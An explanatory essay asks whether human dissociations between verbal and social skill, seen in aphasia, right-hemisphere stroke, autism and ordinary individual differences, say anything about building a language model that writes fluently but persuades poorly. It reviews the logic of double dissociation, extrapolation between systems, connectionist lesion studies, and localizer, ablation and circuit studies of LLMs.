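# Whether human dissociations between social and verbal skill carry over to language models

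## Human dissociations and how language models are made

Skill with words and skill with people tend to go together, but only loosely. Some people speak and write well but often misread others and rarely persuade them, while others handle people with ease despite having little command of language. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly from text and write fluently. Could a model write excellent prose but fail to change anyone's mind, and is the existence of people like that evidence that it could?

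Some people concerned with AI safety hope to build models that are good at language but poor at persuasion. Such models could draft, translate and explain, but would be of little use for manipulating voters or customers. Whether this is possible depends partly on whether the two skills are separable in a model, as they are in some people.

### Terms

Verbal skill here means producing and understanding well-formed, fluent and apt language. Social skill means reading other people and influencing them effectively. Persuasion is one part of it, along with comforting, bargaining and knowing when to keep quiet.

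Most of these depend on theory of mind. Livingston, Carr and Shah (2018) define this in *Recent Advances and New Directions in Measuring Theory of Mind* as the ability to attribute mental states to others to make sense of their behaviour. It means working out what other people believe, want, know or feel. The usual test involves a false belief. One character sees where an object is and leaves the room, a second character moves it, and the participant has to say where the first will look. A participant who gives the object's real location has failed to separate their own knowledge from the character's.

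Verbal and social skill overlap in the use of language. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) separates formal competence, the knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, the ability to use language in the world, for instance to make a request or to flatter someone. Functional competence draws on abilities outside language, including social reasoning. Verbal skill as defined above is a little wider than formal competence, because choosing apt language takes some sense of who is reading, so no definition will separate verbal from social skill completely.

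A dissociation occurs when a person has lost one ability, or has little of it, while another remains intact or high. One such case is weak evidence that the abilities are separate, since the missing one may just be more demanding. A double dissociation adds a second person or group with the opposite pattern. For example, *Dissociations between developmental dyslexias and attention deficits* reports 28 people with dyslexia and normal attention, and 27 with attention deficits and normal reading. Dyslexia therefore cannot consist of poor attention, and neuropsychologists usually go further and infer that the two abilities rely on separate mechanisms.

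A double dissociation between verbal and social skill would require one person who has poor language but understands others well, and another who has good language but doesn't understand others well. Only the second person resembles a language model that writes eloquently but convinces nobody.

### Brain damage

Aphasia is a loss of language that usually follows a stroke. *Intact 1st and 2nd order false belief reasoning in a patient* (2006) describes PH, a patient with aphasia whose grammar was severely impaired. PH had trouble with sentences containing embedded clauses, such as "she thinks that the keys are in the drawer", the constructions that studies of children link most closely to theory of mind. Yet PH performed almost perfectly on ordinary false-belief tasks and on a wordless second-order version, which tests reasoning about what one person thinks another believes. Earlier reports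 had described two similar patients.

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, discuss such cases alongside others in which people with severe aphasia can still solve mathematical problems, plan, and reason about cause and effect. They also cite brain-scan evidence that the language network, the brain areas that respond selectively to language, is largely inactive while healthy people think about other minds.

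The evidence is less clear than the famous patients suggest. *Theory of Mind Deficits in People with Post-Stroke Aphasia*, from the Boston University Center for Brain Recovery, reports on 44 people, most of them with mild symptoms, who took two nonverbal false-belief tasks. Of these, 22% were impaired on one task and 36% on the other. Their scores had no significant link with the severity of their language problems, which is evidence against language loss as the cause, though such a link would be hard to detect in a group with mostly mild aphasia. The researchers suspect that disease of the brain's small blood vessels may play a part. Fedorenko and colleagues expect some patients to lose both kinds of ability, because the language areas lie close to other high-level systems.

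*Theory of mind deficits in non-fluent primary progressive aphasia* reports contrary evidence. Its 14 participants, who had a degenerative form of aphasia, did worse than healthy controls on false-belief videos without words, and their ability to produce complex sentences was the main predictor of their scores. Researchers also dispute what "severe" means. According to *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment*, the well-known patients had chiefly lost grammar and could still match words to pictures well above chance, whereas patients with deeper losses reason poorly. That paper is about reasoning in general, but the same doubt applies to PH, who could still judge how much certainty different mental-state words imply. So an adult can lose most of their grammar and still reason about other minds, but it is less certain whether this holds after the loss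 of nearly all word meaning.

These patients have the wrong profile for the question about models. The reverse cases that Fedorenko and colleagues give, such as Down syndrome and Williams syndrome, involve largely intact language with impaired intellect rather than impaired social skill. Damage to the right side of the brain is a closer match. More than half of people with this damage have trouble communicating, according to Suazo, Blake and Schnur (2026), in *Theory of mind predicts conversational success in early right hemisphere stroke recovery*. They may talk at length, ask few questions, wander off topic or miss a joke, and standard language tests often fail to detect these problems.

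Suazo and colleagues tested 33 such patients, half of them within five days of the stroke, along with 16 healthy controls. Each participant and a researcher held pictures that differed in 12 details and had four and a half minutes to find the differences by talking, without seeing each other's picture. The patients also watched silent false-belief videos. They averaged 62% correct on trials that required tracking a false belief and 88% on control trials with similar demands on memory and attention.

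The best predictor of success in the conversation was the ability to work out another person's belief while setting aside what one knows. Patients who scored one standard deviation higher on that measure scored about half a standard deviation higher on conversational success, after the researchers adjusted for age, education, attention and working memory. The study is a small preprint, and other researchers dispute that a theory-of-mind deficit causes these patients' difficulties. The task was also easier than persuasion, because the partner was cooperative and wanted to be told things.

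### Developmental conditions

Unlike a stroke, which affects a mind that has already formed, autism shapes the mind from early childhood. Some autistic adults have high verbal ability but lasting social difficulty. *Does Faux Pas Detection in Adult Autism Reflect Differences in Social Cognition* notes that older and more able autistic people tend to pass the standard theory-of-mind tasks but still struggle every day to understand what others are thinking. Psychologists responded with harder tests. In one, the participant has to notice a faux pas, a remark that the listener would rather not have heard, made by a speaker who meant no harm.

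*Autism and Religion* cites a meta-analysis in which 3,205 autistic adults scored lower on average than 3,675 non-autistic people on every type of theory-of-mind task, but stresses that not all autistic people have such deficits.

*Evaluative contexts facilitate implicit mentalizing* notes that many autistic people with greater verbal ability pass these tests, and that some may do so by compensating, using slow, deliberate reasoning in place of quick intuition. If that is right, verbal skill can partly substitute for a weak social sense, at least on a written test with no time pressure, which allows more time to reason than a conversation does. The tests measure how well people read others, not how well they persuade them, so the results don't show that anyone is unpersuasive.

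### Ordinary differences

Social and verbal skill can diverge even in healthy people. Psychologists measure how closely two abilities track each other with a correlation, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly. *A meta-analysis of the relationship between emotion recognition ability and intelligence* (Schlegel, Palese and colleagues, 2020) pooled 133 samples and found a correlation of 0.19 between intelligence and the ability to recognise emotions from faces, voices and posture. The correlation was similar for different types of intelligence, including crystallized intelligence, which covers learned knowledge. In healthy volunteers, *Interpersonal problems and recognition of facial emotions in healthy individuals* found no correlation between verbal intelligence and the ability to recognise emotions in faces.

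Broader social tests give higher correlations. In *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?*, also a meta-analysis, tests of social, emotional and personal intelligence correlated at 0.35 to 0.41 with comprehension knowledge, roughly a person's store of words and facts. One estimate, between social intelligence and reading and writing ability, was far higher at 0.78, but the number of available results probably explains much of that outlier. Some of the overlap may also come from the tests themselves, since written social problems also test reading.

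If scores on both skills follow the usual bell curve, a correlation of 0.4 means that about 63 of every 100 people who are above the median in verbal skill will also be above the median in social skill, and 37 will not. At a correlation of 0.19, the split is about 56 to 44. Articulate people with below-average social scores are therefore common, and most of them have no injury or diagnosis that explains the low scores.

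### Persuasiveness and the listener

Persuasiveness is how far a message or conversation shifts attitudes or behaviour, compared with a control group. Suppose a city is considering a charge on cars that enter the centre, and researchers recruit 2,000 residents. They pick 1,000 at random to discuss the charge with a model that argues for it, while the other 1,000 chat with the same model about cooking. Afterwards, 46% of the first group support the charge, compared with 41% of the control group, so the effect of the argument is 5 percentage points.

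The control group matters because opinions also change for other reasons. Suppose 38% of residents supported the charge at first. Without the control group, the researchers would have credited the model with 8 points, even though 3 came from something else, perhaps a news story that week.

The result also depends on who is listening. Suppose half the residents had no settled view and half had firmly made up their minds. The argument might have moved the undecided by 9 points and the decided by 1, an average of the same 5. In a suburb where nearly everyone has already decided, the same model with the same arguments would score close to 1. Listeners' trust in the source, knowledge of the subject and personal interest in the outcome also affect the result, and those who already agree can't be persuaded further.

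A low score can therefore mean that the persuader is poor, that the persuader barely tried, or that the audience was stubborn. The same is true of people. An eloquent person who never wins an argument at work may just have difficult colleagues, and hardly anyone has compared such people with a control group.

### Pretraining and post-training

Developers make a language model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the web. Given the words "She thanked him, but her voice was", it assigns a probability to each possible continuation. The training program compares these probabilities with the word that came next and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its prediction. After a vast number of adjustments, the model can continue almost any text, including an argument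 between two people who want different things.

Post-training is later training that shapes how the model behaves, for example by teaching it to act as a helpful assistant. Developers give the model sample answers to imitate. They also ask people to compare answers and adjust the model towards the ones those people prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. For some tasks, such as writing code, they can reward answers that pass an automatic check.

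The two training stages may contribute differently to verbal and social skill. Mahowald and colleagues argue that predicting text is enough to produce formal competence, while functional competence often needs further training. They add that claims about models passing theory-of-mind tests often concern models that have had this further training. The models they discuss are now old and their scores out of date, but the distinction still helps show where a skill came from. They also warn against the common mistake of inferring good thinking from good language, and fluency is an equally poor guide to social skill. The inference from language to thinking feels natural because, until recently, all the fluent speakers people had known were human.

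Unlike a human speaker, a model trained only on text has no body, and so no facial expression or voice to control. It had no childhood in which it lost a friend over a clumsy remark. It also has no stake in whether the reader agrees, because nothing happens to it if they don't.

A language model has a huge written record left by people who had all of these. Mahowald and colleagues think that a model trained on language alone could in principle acquire much of functional competence, because so much human knowledge is conveyed in words. They note that children who gain access to language late also develop social reasoning late, which suggests that people, too, get some of their understanding of others from language. Post-training then adds readers' reactions, though they usually say which answer they prefer and seldom whether it changed their minds.

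## The argument that human evidence does not transfer

People and language models come by their skills so differently that someone could reasonably doubt whether a stroke patient tells us anything about a chatbot. Written out in steps, the doubt looks like this:

1. When verbal and social skill come apart in people, the causes are things such as separate neural systems, motivation, affect (emotion and mood) and embodiment (having a voice, a face and a body).
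2. Language models trained on text lack those causes.
3. A dissociation in one kind of system is evidence about another kind only if the two share the causes that produce it.
4. So human dissociations say little about whether language models can be fluent but unpersuasive.

Examples of the listed causes are easy to think of. PH, the patient with aphasia, could still reason about beliefs, presumably because the stroke damaged one system and spared another. Some articulate people persuade badly because they don't care whether anyone agrees, panic in front of a group, or speak in a monotone.

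The list of causes may be incomplete, though. A solicitor who has drafted contracts for thirty years but never faced a jury may write very well and argue badly for lack of practice. A model could have the same gap if its training included a lot of practice at writing and little at arguing. It is hard to say how many articulate people are unpersuasive for a reason that could also apply to a model.

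### What the conclusion leaves open

Even if the argument is sound, it only removes evidence that social and verbal skill can dissociate in models, without showing that they can't. Suppose an engineer thought there was a 50% chance that someone could build a fluent model with little power to persuade, and raised that to 70% after reading about patients with right-hemisphere strokes. If she accepts the argument, she should return to 50%, but she has no reason to go lower.

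The argument also applies to human evidence that the two skills go together. Verbal and social skill are modestly correlated in people, perhaps because of schooling or general health. If models lack the causes of that correlation, it is no better a guide than the patients are to whether a model that is good with words will also be good with people.

### Extrapolating from one kind of system to another

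The argument depends mostly on the premise about shared causes. Neuropsychologists rely on a similar premise when they generalize from one patient to everyone else. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) explains that they assume all people without brain damage have the same arrangement of mental components, and that an injury can remove components but not add new ones. These assumptions make PH's case informative about people with no injury. Nobody has a comparable reason to assume that a language model has the human arrangement.

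Philosophers of science call this kind of inference extrapolation. Daniel Steel's book *Across the Boundaries* (2008) is about when it works, and Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reviews the book with research on language models in mind. Steel's main example is aflatoxins, poisons produced by mould. They cause cancer in rats, but researchers did not find the same effect in mice, which leaves open whether people are more like rats or mice in this respect.

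The simplest policy, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a known reason why it shouldn't. Trott points out that this makes extrapolation easier to justify the less anyone knows about the two systems. Knowing less about how stroke patients' brains and chatbots work would therefore make it easier to justify applying findings from one to the other.

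Asking for shared causes avoids this problem but runs into another, the extrapolator's circle. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, supposes that X causes Y in one population through an intermediate step, Z. Before applying this to a new population, a careful researcher would check that X leads to Z there and that Z leads to Y. But after checking both, the researcher already knows that X causes Y in the new population and no longer needs evidence from the old one.

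The same problem arises in applying evidence from right-hemisphere patients to language models. The patients' brain injury is thought to impair their ability to track other people's beliefs and so make their conversation worse, while vocabulary and grammar survive. To justify applying this to a model, a researcher would have to show that the model's tracking of beliefs can be disrupted, and that this makes the model less persuasive but leaves its prose fluent. Those results would demonstrate the dissociation in the model directly, so the researcher would no longer need the patient evidence.

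A rough similarity between the two systems isn't enough to avoid this work. Khosrowi notes that populations can differ in how much of some factor they have, in how strongly it acts, or in whether a causal link exists. In his example, extra teaching helps pupils in one place but harms them in another, where classmates look down on anyone who needs it. Similarly, knowing a lot about the listener might help a human canvasser but hurt a chatbot, if people find it sinister that a program knows so much about them.

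Steel avoids the circle through comparative process tracing. Researchers compare only the stages where an important difference is most likely to show up, rather than checking the whole chain in the new population. With aflatoxins, the first phase of metabolism was similar in mice, rats and humans. In the second phase, mice neutralised the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Researchers could therefore conclude that rats were the better guide to humans without giving people the poison. For persuasion, a natural stage to compare is the one where the speaker works out what the listener believes.

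Khosrowi doubts that this method helps much with prediction. The researchers who studied aflatoxins were trying to explain something they had already observed, that people who ate contaminated food had more liver cancer. Someone asking how a future model will behave has no such observation to start from. But Khosrowi is criticizing economists who rely on observational statistics, and people who study language models can run experiments.

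The best reason for giving human evidence a small role is that researchers can study language models directly. Steel observes that extrapolation is worthwhile only when there are important limits on studying the target directly. Researchers cannot ethically give people aflatoxins to see what happens, but they can retrain a model, disable parts of it, or test it in debates with 2,000 volunteers. Trott is mostly interested in the opposite inference, from language models to human minds, where the limits on studying the target are real. For questions about models, evidence from patients is more useful as a source of hypotheses. For instance, it gives researchers a reason to try disabling a model's ability to track beliefs.

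The premise about shared causes is therefore reasonable but too strict as worded. Evidence comes in degrees, so the human cases would provide some evidence about models if there were good reason to think that people and models share one important cause.

### The reply from task demands

One such cause may lie in the tasks themselves. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, give the example of a person with a damaged knee who can walk normally but has trouble running, which demands more of the same knee. Similarly, if persuading someone takes information that fluent writing does not, any system could have enough information to write fluently but too little to persuade.

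The city considering a charge on cars could post the same well-written letter about cleaner air to every household. A baker who makes deliveries by van at five in the morning wants to know how the charge will affect her costs, but the letter doesn't mention vans. A letter has no brain, moods or body, so the causes in the original argument can't explain why it fails to persuade her. It fails because its writer didn't know about her van or didn't think to mention it. A language model that wrote the letter without knowing about the van would fail in the same way.

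The strongest reply to the argument is that even if evidence transfers only where causes are shared, people and models do share one cause, because the listener is human in both cases. Findings about human listeners, such as what they need to hear before they change their minds, should therefore carry over to models better than findings about the speaker's brain. They won't carry over perfectly, since people may trust a program more or less than they would trust a person making the same case.

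The reply shows that a system could be fluent but unpersuasive if persuasion needs the extra information. It does not show how likely such a system is. A sense of what people want often helps a model predict text, so almost every model that learns to write well might also learn a good deal about readers.

It also leaves open how large the gap is. In the earlier example, the model's argument for the charge raised support by 5 percentage points. Suppose 4 of those points came from facts and reasons that would work on almost anyone, and 1 came from fitting them to the listener. A model with no grasp of its listeners would still raise support by 4 points, which would be little improvement for anyone worried about manipulation. If the split were reversed, the same model would raise support by only 1 point. Finding out which split is closer to the truth requires measurement.

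### What a dissociation shows about structure

A single dissociation is weak evidence for separate systems, as a small calculation shows. Suppose verbal and social tasks both draw on one shared resource, such as attention, and a healthy person has 1.0 units of it. The verbal task needs 0.4 units and the social task 0.8.

An injury that removes 0.4 of the resource leaves 0.6, which is enough for the verbal task but not for the social one, so the patient talks well but misreads people. An injury that removes 0.1 spares both abilities, and one that removes 0.7 destroys both. The patient who lost 0.4 appears to have a broken social system and an intact language system, but actually has a single, partly damaged system that supports both abilities.

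The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice calls this a resource artefact. Davies quotes his example of a patient who can still read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are harder, so the patient's difficulty does not by itself show that the brain has separate systems for common and rare words. Shallice's *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure*, a summary of his 1988 book, lists differences in resources among the artefacts that can mislead researchers who draw conclusions from single cases.

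Chater, a psychologist who is otherwise sceptical of inferences from dissociations, points out that even one dissociation counts heavily against a class of theories if none of them can reproduce it.

Whether social and verbal skill use one system or two would matter to a developer who wanted a fluent model with little power to persuade. If the systems were separate, the developer could in principle weaken the social one and leave the rest alone. If both skills drew on one shared resource, cutting it to 0.6 would also leave the model unable to do any other task that needs more than 0.6, perhaps including legal drafting or difficult translation.

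A double dissociation rules out the simple version of the shared-resource explanation. Suppose a second patient reads people well but can't manage the verbal task. Success at the social task means at least 0.8 of the resource is left, and the verbal task needs only 0.4, so this patient should be able to do both. Damage to the shared resource therefore can't explain both patients.

In a real example from memory research, the leading theory in the 1960s held that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. The theory could explain why the patient HM could repeat six digits but could not store new events after surgery on both sides of his brain. But it could not explain how another patient, KF, learned new material normally after a head injury that left him able to recall only the first of two digits. When Shallice first heard about KF from a colleague, he told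 her such a case was "theoretically impossible". Together, the two patients helped persuade psychologists that there is another route into long-term memory.

When tests give graded scores rather than a pass or fail, damage to a single shared resource can look like a double dissociation. Suppose verbal performance holds up under mild damage but collapses under severe damage, while social performance falls steadily. A mildly injured patient might score 95 on the verbal test and 70 on the social one, and a severely injured patient might score 10 and 30. Each patient does better on a different test, but the mildly injured patient scores higher on both, so different amounts of damage to one resource can explain the results.

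Shallice therefore recommends comparing the patients with each other. One patient has to do better than the other on the verbal task and worse on the social task. PH and the right-hemisphere patients seem to fit this pattern, since PH did better on false-belief tasks and the others presumably had better grammar. But the researchers used different tests, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Even this crossover rules out a single resource only if we assume that having more of it never makes either task worse. A quantity that helped with one task and hindered the other could produce the crossover by itself. In 1988, John Dunn and Kim Kirsner therefore looked for a more demanding pattern, which they called a reversed association, in which scores on the two tasks move in opposite directions in one comparison and in the same direction in another.

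Suppose one patient scores 90 on the verbal test and 40 on the social one, a second scores 40 and 90, and a third scores 30 on both. A single quantity that helps with both tasks can't explain how the first two patients differ. If it helps with one task and hinders the other, it can't explain why the third patient scores lower than the other two on both tests. According to the psychologists Kadlec and van Rooij, who build on this work, this pattern, called a reversed association, is enough to infer that at least two processes are involved. The conclusion is modest, because both processes could contribute to both tasks.

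### A double dissociation without separate parts

A system in which every part does both jobs can still produce a double dissociation. Suppose components A and B each supply 1.0 unit of a resource. The verbal task needs 0.8 from A and 0.3 from B, and the social task needs 0.3 from A and 0.8 from B. Halving A then breaks only the verbal task, and halving B breaks only the social one, even though neither component is a language system or a social system.

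*Double dissociation without modularity* (Plaut, 1995) showed that something like this can happen in a working network. Plaut studied a connectionist network, a program made of simple units with adjustable connections. Such a network learns from examples much as a language model does, but on a tiny scale. Plaut's read words aloud by way of their meanings, and it learned 40 words, according to *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005). One group of units represented each word's letters, another its meaning and another its sounds. A further group, the clean-up units, moved a roughly correct meaning towards the exact one.

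Plaut then damaged the trained network in two places. Removing connections leading out of the letter units mostly impaired its reading of abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units for meaning mostly impaired its reading of concrete words. Human patients show a similar contrast. A patient known as CAV could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, while PW could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. Some psychologists had taken such patients as evidence that the brain handles the two types of word separately.

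The network used the same parts to read abstract and concrete words, including both places that Plaut damaged, but it relied on them to different degrees. Abstract words had fewer features of meaning, so reading them relied less on the clean-up units and more on the direct connections from the letters. Concrete words had many features and relied more on the clean-up units.

Bullinaria thinks the disagreement over this result is largely about the word "module". If two places in a network contribute differently to two tasks, some people will call them modules and others won't, so he would rather everyone dropped the word and described the networks. When he and Nick Chater randomly damaged large networks in which the work was spread evenly over many units, they found only single dissociations. Regular and frequent items survived longest, and the reverse didn't happen once they had controlled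 for frequency. Small networks produced convincing double dissociations, but only because each unit mattered so much that it behaved like a module.

If the same holds for networks as large as language models, random damage should make a model lose its harder skill first, whichever that is. A double dissociation would then suggest that some of the model's parts specialise, even if none does only one job.

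Malharin and colleagues found that chance can also affect which words suffer after damage. They built a simpler network with only two sets of connections, from letters to meanings and among the meanings themselves. They trained ten versions on 80 words and made ten copies of each to get 100 simulated patients. Then they removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. After damage to the connections from letters to meanings, most networks did worse on abstract words, but some did worse on concrete words, even though the kind and extent of damage were the same. Damage to the connections among meanings almost always hurt concrete words more.

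Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, interpret apparent double dissociations in their single-mechanism network as the two ends of a bell curve. This is a problem for a field that relies on famous individual patients. If a hundred patients have much the same injury and researchers write up the two with the most lopsided scores, the pair may look like proof of separate systems when most of the difference between them is due to chance. Plaut raised the same worry about single cases, because equally large lesions to his network had varied effects.

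The inference can also fail when a system does have separate parts. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes the effects of systematically damaging a simple electrical system, and argues that double dissociations in a system made of separate parts usually won't reveal what those parts are.

Double dissociations still have value. Davies argues that neuropsychologists never needed them to be proof. Like other scientists, neuropsychologists look for the best explanation of all the evidence, and separate systems are often a good explanation, especially when the patients' injuries are in different places. The case for a separate language network in the brain is stronger because it rests on scans of healthy people as well as on patients like PH.

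Plaut's result bears more directly on language models than the patients do, because it comes from an artificial network. It shows that a network can lose one ability and keep another without having a separate system for each, so a model that lacks the brain's divisions might still dissociate. But training had taught his network to read both types of word, and it did so until he deliberately damaged it. Researchers can test whether a language model could lose either verbal or social skill and keep the other by switching off groups of its units.

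## Separate systems in brains and in models

The first cause of the human dissociations that language models supposedly lack is separate neural systems. Researchers can check this directly when a developer has released a model, because they can read every number inside it. Since 2024, several groups have used methods from brain science to test whether one set of a model's parts handles language and another handles reasoning about people.

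### The division in the human brain

The human language network lies in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left side. Neuroscientists find it by scanning volunteers as they read sentences and then lists of made-up words. Both tasks require vision and attention, so areas that respond more to sentences are probably doing something specific to language. According to Mahowald and colleagues, these areas respond when people read, hear or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, listen to music or reason about someone's mental state.

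Researchers use a different contrast to locate the theory of mind network. Volunteers read some stories about a person with a false belief and others about a photograph that has gone out of date. Both kinds of story involve a wrong representation of the world, but only the first involves a mind. The areas that respond more to false beliefs also respond strongly to jokes, sarcasm and hints, where the listener has to work out what the speaker intends. An ordinary conversation therefore uses both networks, even though they occupy different parts of the brain.

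Cases such as that of PH, who kept theory of mind after losing most grammar, are consistent with separate systems for language and social reasoning. Mahowald and colleagues add that people with severe aphasia, some of whom have only a handful of words left, can still handle complex social situations. That would extend the finding to much more severe language loss, though handling social situations is a less strict standard than passing a false-belief test.

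Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, cite a 2022 study by Shain and colleagues for the separation between language and theory of mind, but they also cite critics of such a clean split. Murphy and Woolnough think the case for it relies too heavily on scans that show which brain areas respond selectively. Forkel and Hagoort question whether formal and functional language use can be separated at all.

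### How a model could come to specialise

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, so the model can connect "she" with a baker mentioned three sentences earlier. Multi-layer perceptrons then process the information at each position. Their elements are called neurons, by loose analogy with the brain.

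A language model processes all text through the same layers, and its engineers don't assign some neurons to grammar and others to reasoning about people. Any such specialisation has to develop during training.

Mahowald and colleagues suspect that a model needs such a division to use language as people do. They call it emergent modularity if it develops in training and architectural modularity if engineers build it in. One example of architectural modularity is a language model attached to a separate program that tracks where things are and what each character believes. Another is a mixture-of-experts model, which has several sub-networks that can specialise in different calculations. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) mentions a recent version by AlKhamissi and others in which the sub-networks are aligned with networks in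 the brain.

A developer who wants a fluent model with little power to persuade could delete its built-in social expert, but labelling one sub-network "social" doesn't keep social knowledge out of the others. A language expert trained on novels and newspaper columns could learn a good deal about what readers want to hear, and deleting the social expert would not remove that knowledge.

### Localizers, ablation and circuits

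Most standard models have no labelled experts, so researchers have to find any specialised parts themselves. One tool is the localizer, which contrasts two sets of texts, much like the localizers neuroscientists use in brain scanning. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) contrasted false-belief stories with matching stories. In one false-belief story, Mia moves Tom's keys from a bowl to a drawer while he is out running. In a matching story, a transport agency changes a bus time after printing the timetable, and the model has to give the time on the old timetable.

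The researchers run both sets of stories through the model. For each unit, one of the many numbers a layer passes on, they record its value, or activation, just before the model answers. They then compare the unit's values on the two sets with a t-test, which divides the difference between the averages by a measure of how much the values vary. A unit that averages 3 on belief stories and 1 on timetable stories gets a high score if its values hardly vary within each set, and a low score if they swing between −20 and 20. The researchers keep the highest-scoring units, often the top 1%.

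A high score shows only that a unit responds differently to the two sets. To find out whether the model depends on the selected units, researchers switch them off and test the model again, a method called ablation. For comparison, they separately switch off the same number of other units, since removing any 1% of a model's units might impair it.

The effect of switching off a unit also depends on how researchers do it. The simplest method is to set the unit's value to zero. But if the value is normally around 40, a zero gives later layers an input they never received in training, and the model may fail for that reason alone. A less disruptive method replaces the value with the unit's average, or with its value on a similar text that has a different answer.

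Circuit analysis is a harder test. Researchers look for a circuit, which is a small set of components and connections that can do a task without help from the rest of the model. They start with pairs of inputs that need different answers, such as "The keys on the cabinet", which needs the verb "are", and "The key on the cabinet", which needs "is". They estimate how much each connection contributes to predicting the correct verb and keep those that contribute most. Then they run the model on the first phrase while giving all the other connections the values they had for the second. If the model still predicts "are", the circuit contains most of what the task requires.

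Hanna and colleagues express the result as a score called faithfulness:

F = (circuit − corrupted) / (full − corrupted)

Suppose the full model gives plural verbs a probability 0.8 higher than singular ones. When all its connections carry values from the wrong phrase, the difference is −0.7. When only the circuit's connections carry the right values, it is 0.6, so the circuit recovers 1.3 of the 1.5 lost, a faithfulness of 87%. Hanna and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85%.

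### Grammar and reasoning

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the contrast between sentences and non-words to language models. Switching off the units identified by this contrast harmed performance on language tasks more than switching off the same number of other units. EPFL's *New preprint* (2025), an announcement from the Swiss university where most of the team worked, reported that the team had examined 18 models and found units mirroring three of the brain's networks, including the one for theory of mind. The evidence for language was much firmer than the rest. Han and colleagues describe the results for reasoning as mixed.

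Hanna and colleagues doubt even the result for language. A few units in language models have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and a method based on differences in activation may select them because their values are so large. Everything the model does depends on these units, and merely rounding their values can ruin it. Ablating them would therefore damage other abilities as well as language.

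The t-test offers some protection because it gives lower scores to units whose values vary a lot. But comparing against a random sample of other units isn't conclusive, because the sample would contain few of these outliers. Testing whether the model can still do other things after the ablation is a better check.

Hanna and colleagues instead used circuits to study five base models, which had been through pretraining but no post-training. Each model had 2 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Five of the ten tasks tested formal competence, such as making verbs agree with subjects or forming the plural of an invented word like "trult". The other five tested functional competence, such as remembering which box holds an apple or naming a country's capital.

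If these models had a language network like the brain's, the circuits for formal tasks should share most of their connections with each other and few with the circuits for functional tasks. The researchers measured overlap as the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between a formal and a functional task, and 0.11 between two functional tasks. If two circuits have 100 connections each, an overlap of 0.15 means they share about 26, and 0.11 means they share about 20.

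Tasks that resembled each other overlapped more. Naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country had an overlap of 0.43, and three tasks that require tracking people or objects averaged 0.27. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units (2025)* used a localizer instead of circuits and also found shared parts among closely related grammar tasks. So a model may reuse parts for similar problems without having a single system for grammar as a whole.

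The split was clearer when Hanna and colleagues ran each task using another task's circuit. Formal circuits recovered a median of 11% of performance on other formal tasks, and functional circuits recovered 14% on other functional tasks. When the circuit and the task were of different types, the medians were only 1% and 5%. A clustering program that sorted tasks by which circuits could perform them put all the formal tasks, and no functional ones, in one group.

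The two measures can disagree because overlap counts every connection equally, while testing a circuit on a task gives more weight to the connections that matter most. Hanna and colleagues consider both valid. Even on the more favourable measure, a circuit for one point of grammar typically recovers about a tenth of the model's performance on another, which is far from the unified language network that neuroscientists describe.

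The experiment also provides no direct evidence about social skill. Hanna and colleagues left out social reasoning because language models were generally poor at it, and searching for a task's circuit works best when the model can do the task.

### The search for theory-of-mind units

Tsvilodub and colleagues looked for social units in language models. They tested 48 models and carried out ablations on 20 of them, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, to find out whether theory of mind shares parts with pragmatics. Pragmatics is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, such as recognizing that someone who says "Great, we'll be early" in a traffic jam means they'll be late.

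The researchers used GPT-5 to write 100 new stories of each type, modelled on stories from brain-scanning experiments. The stories were about false beliefs and desires, irony and deceit, bargaining games, or deliberately causing harm. They found the units that responded to each contrast and set them to zero. As a control, they separately removed the same number of the least responsive units.

Averaged over all models and story sets, removing the theory-of-mind units lowered scores on both theory of mind and pragmatics more than removing the control units did. It caused no credible loss on two tests of general language ability, meaning that the 95% range of plausible values included zero. This looks like the dissociation a developer would want, with social skill damaged and language intact.

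The numbers give weaker support for a separation. On the statistical model's scale, the estimated loss was 0.25 for theory of mind and 0.30 for pragmatics. For language it was 0.13, with a range from a gain of 0.10 to a loss of 0.35. The language loss could therefore have been zero, or it could have exceeded the estimated loss in theory of mind. With only two language tests, against about twenty social and pragmatic ones, the language estimate was bound to be rough.

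To show that the units were selective, the researchers needed evidence that pragmatics suffered more than language. The estimated difference was 0.17, with a range of −0.07 to 0.41, which includes zero. The fact that only one loss was clearly above zero doesn't establish that the two losses differed.

Most of the damage also had little to do with theory of mind. The loss of 0.25 was only 0.06 greater than the loss from removing the control units, which barely responded to the contrast.

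The effect also depended on which stories were used to find the units. Disabling the units found with false-belief stories and bargaining games did more damage than disabling their controls, but disabling those found with irony and deceit did not. Tsvilodub and colleagues find the second result puzzling because irony is part of pragmatics.

The researchers then gave 13 of the models an entity-tracking test, in which the model reads what is in each of several boxes and has to recall the contents of one. For most of the localizers, removing the theory-of-mind units reduced performance on this test the most, although the test doesn't require reasoning about beliefs. Performance on reasoning by analogy fell less.

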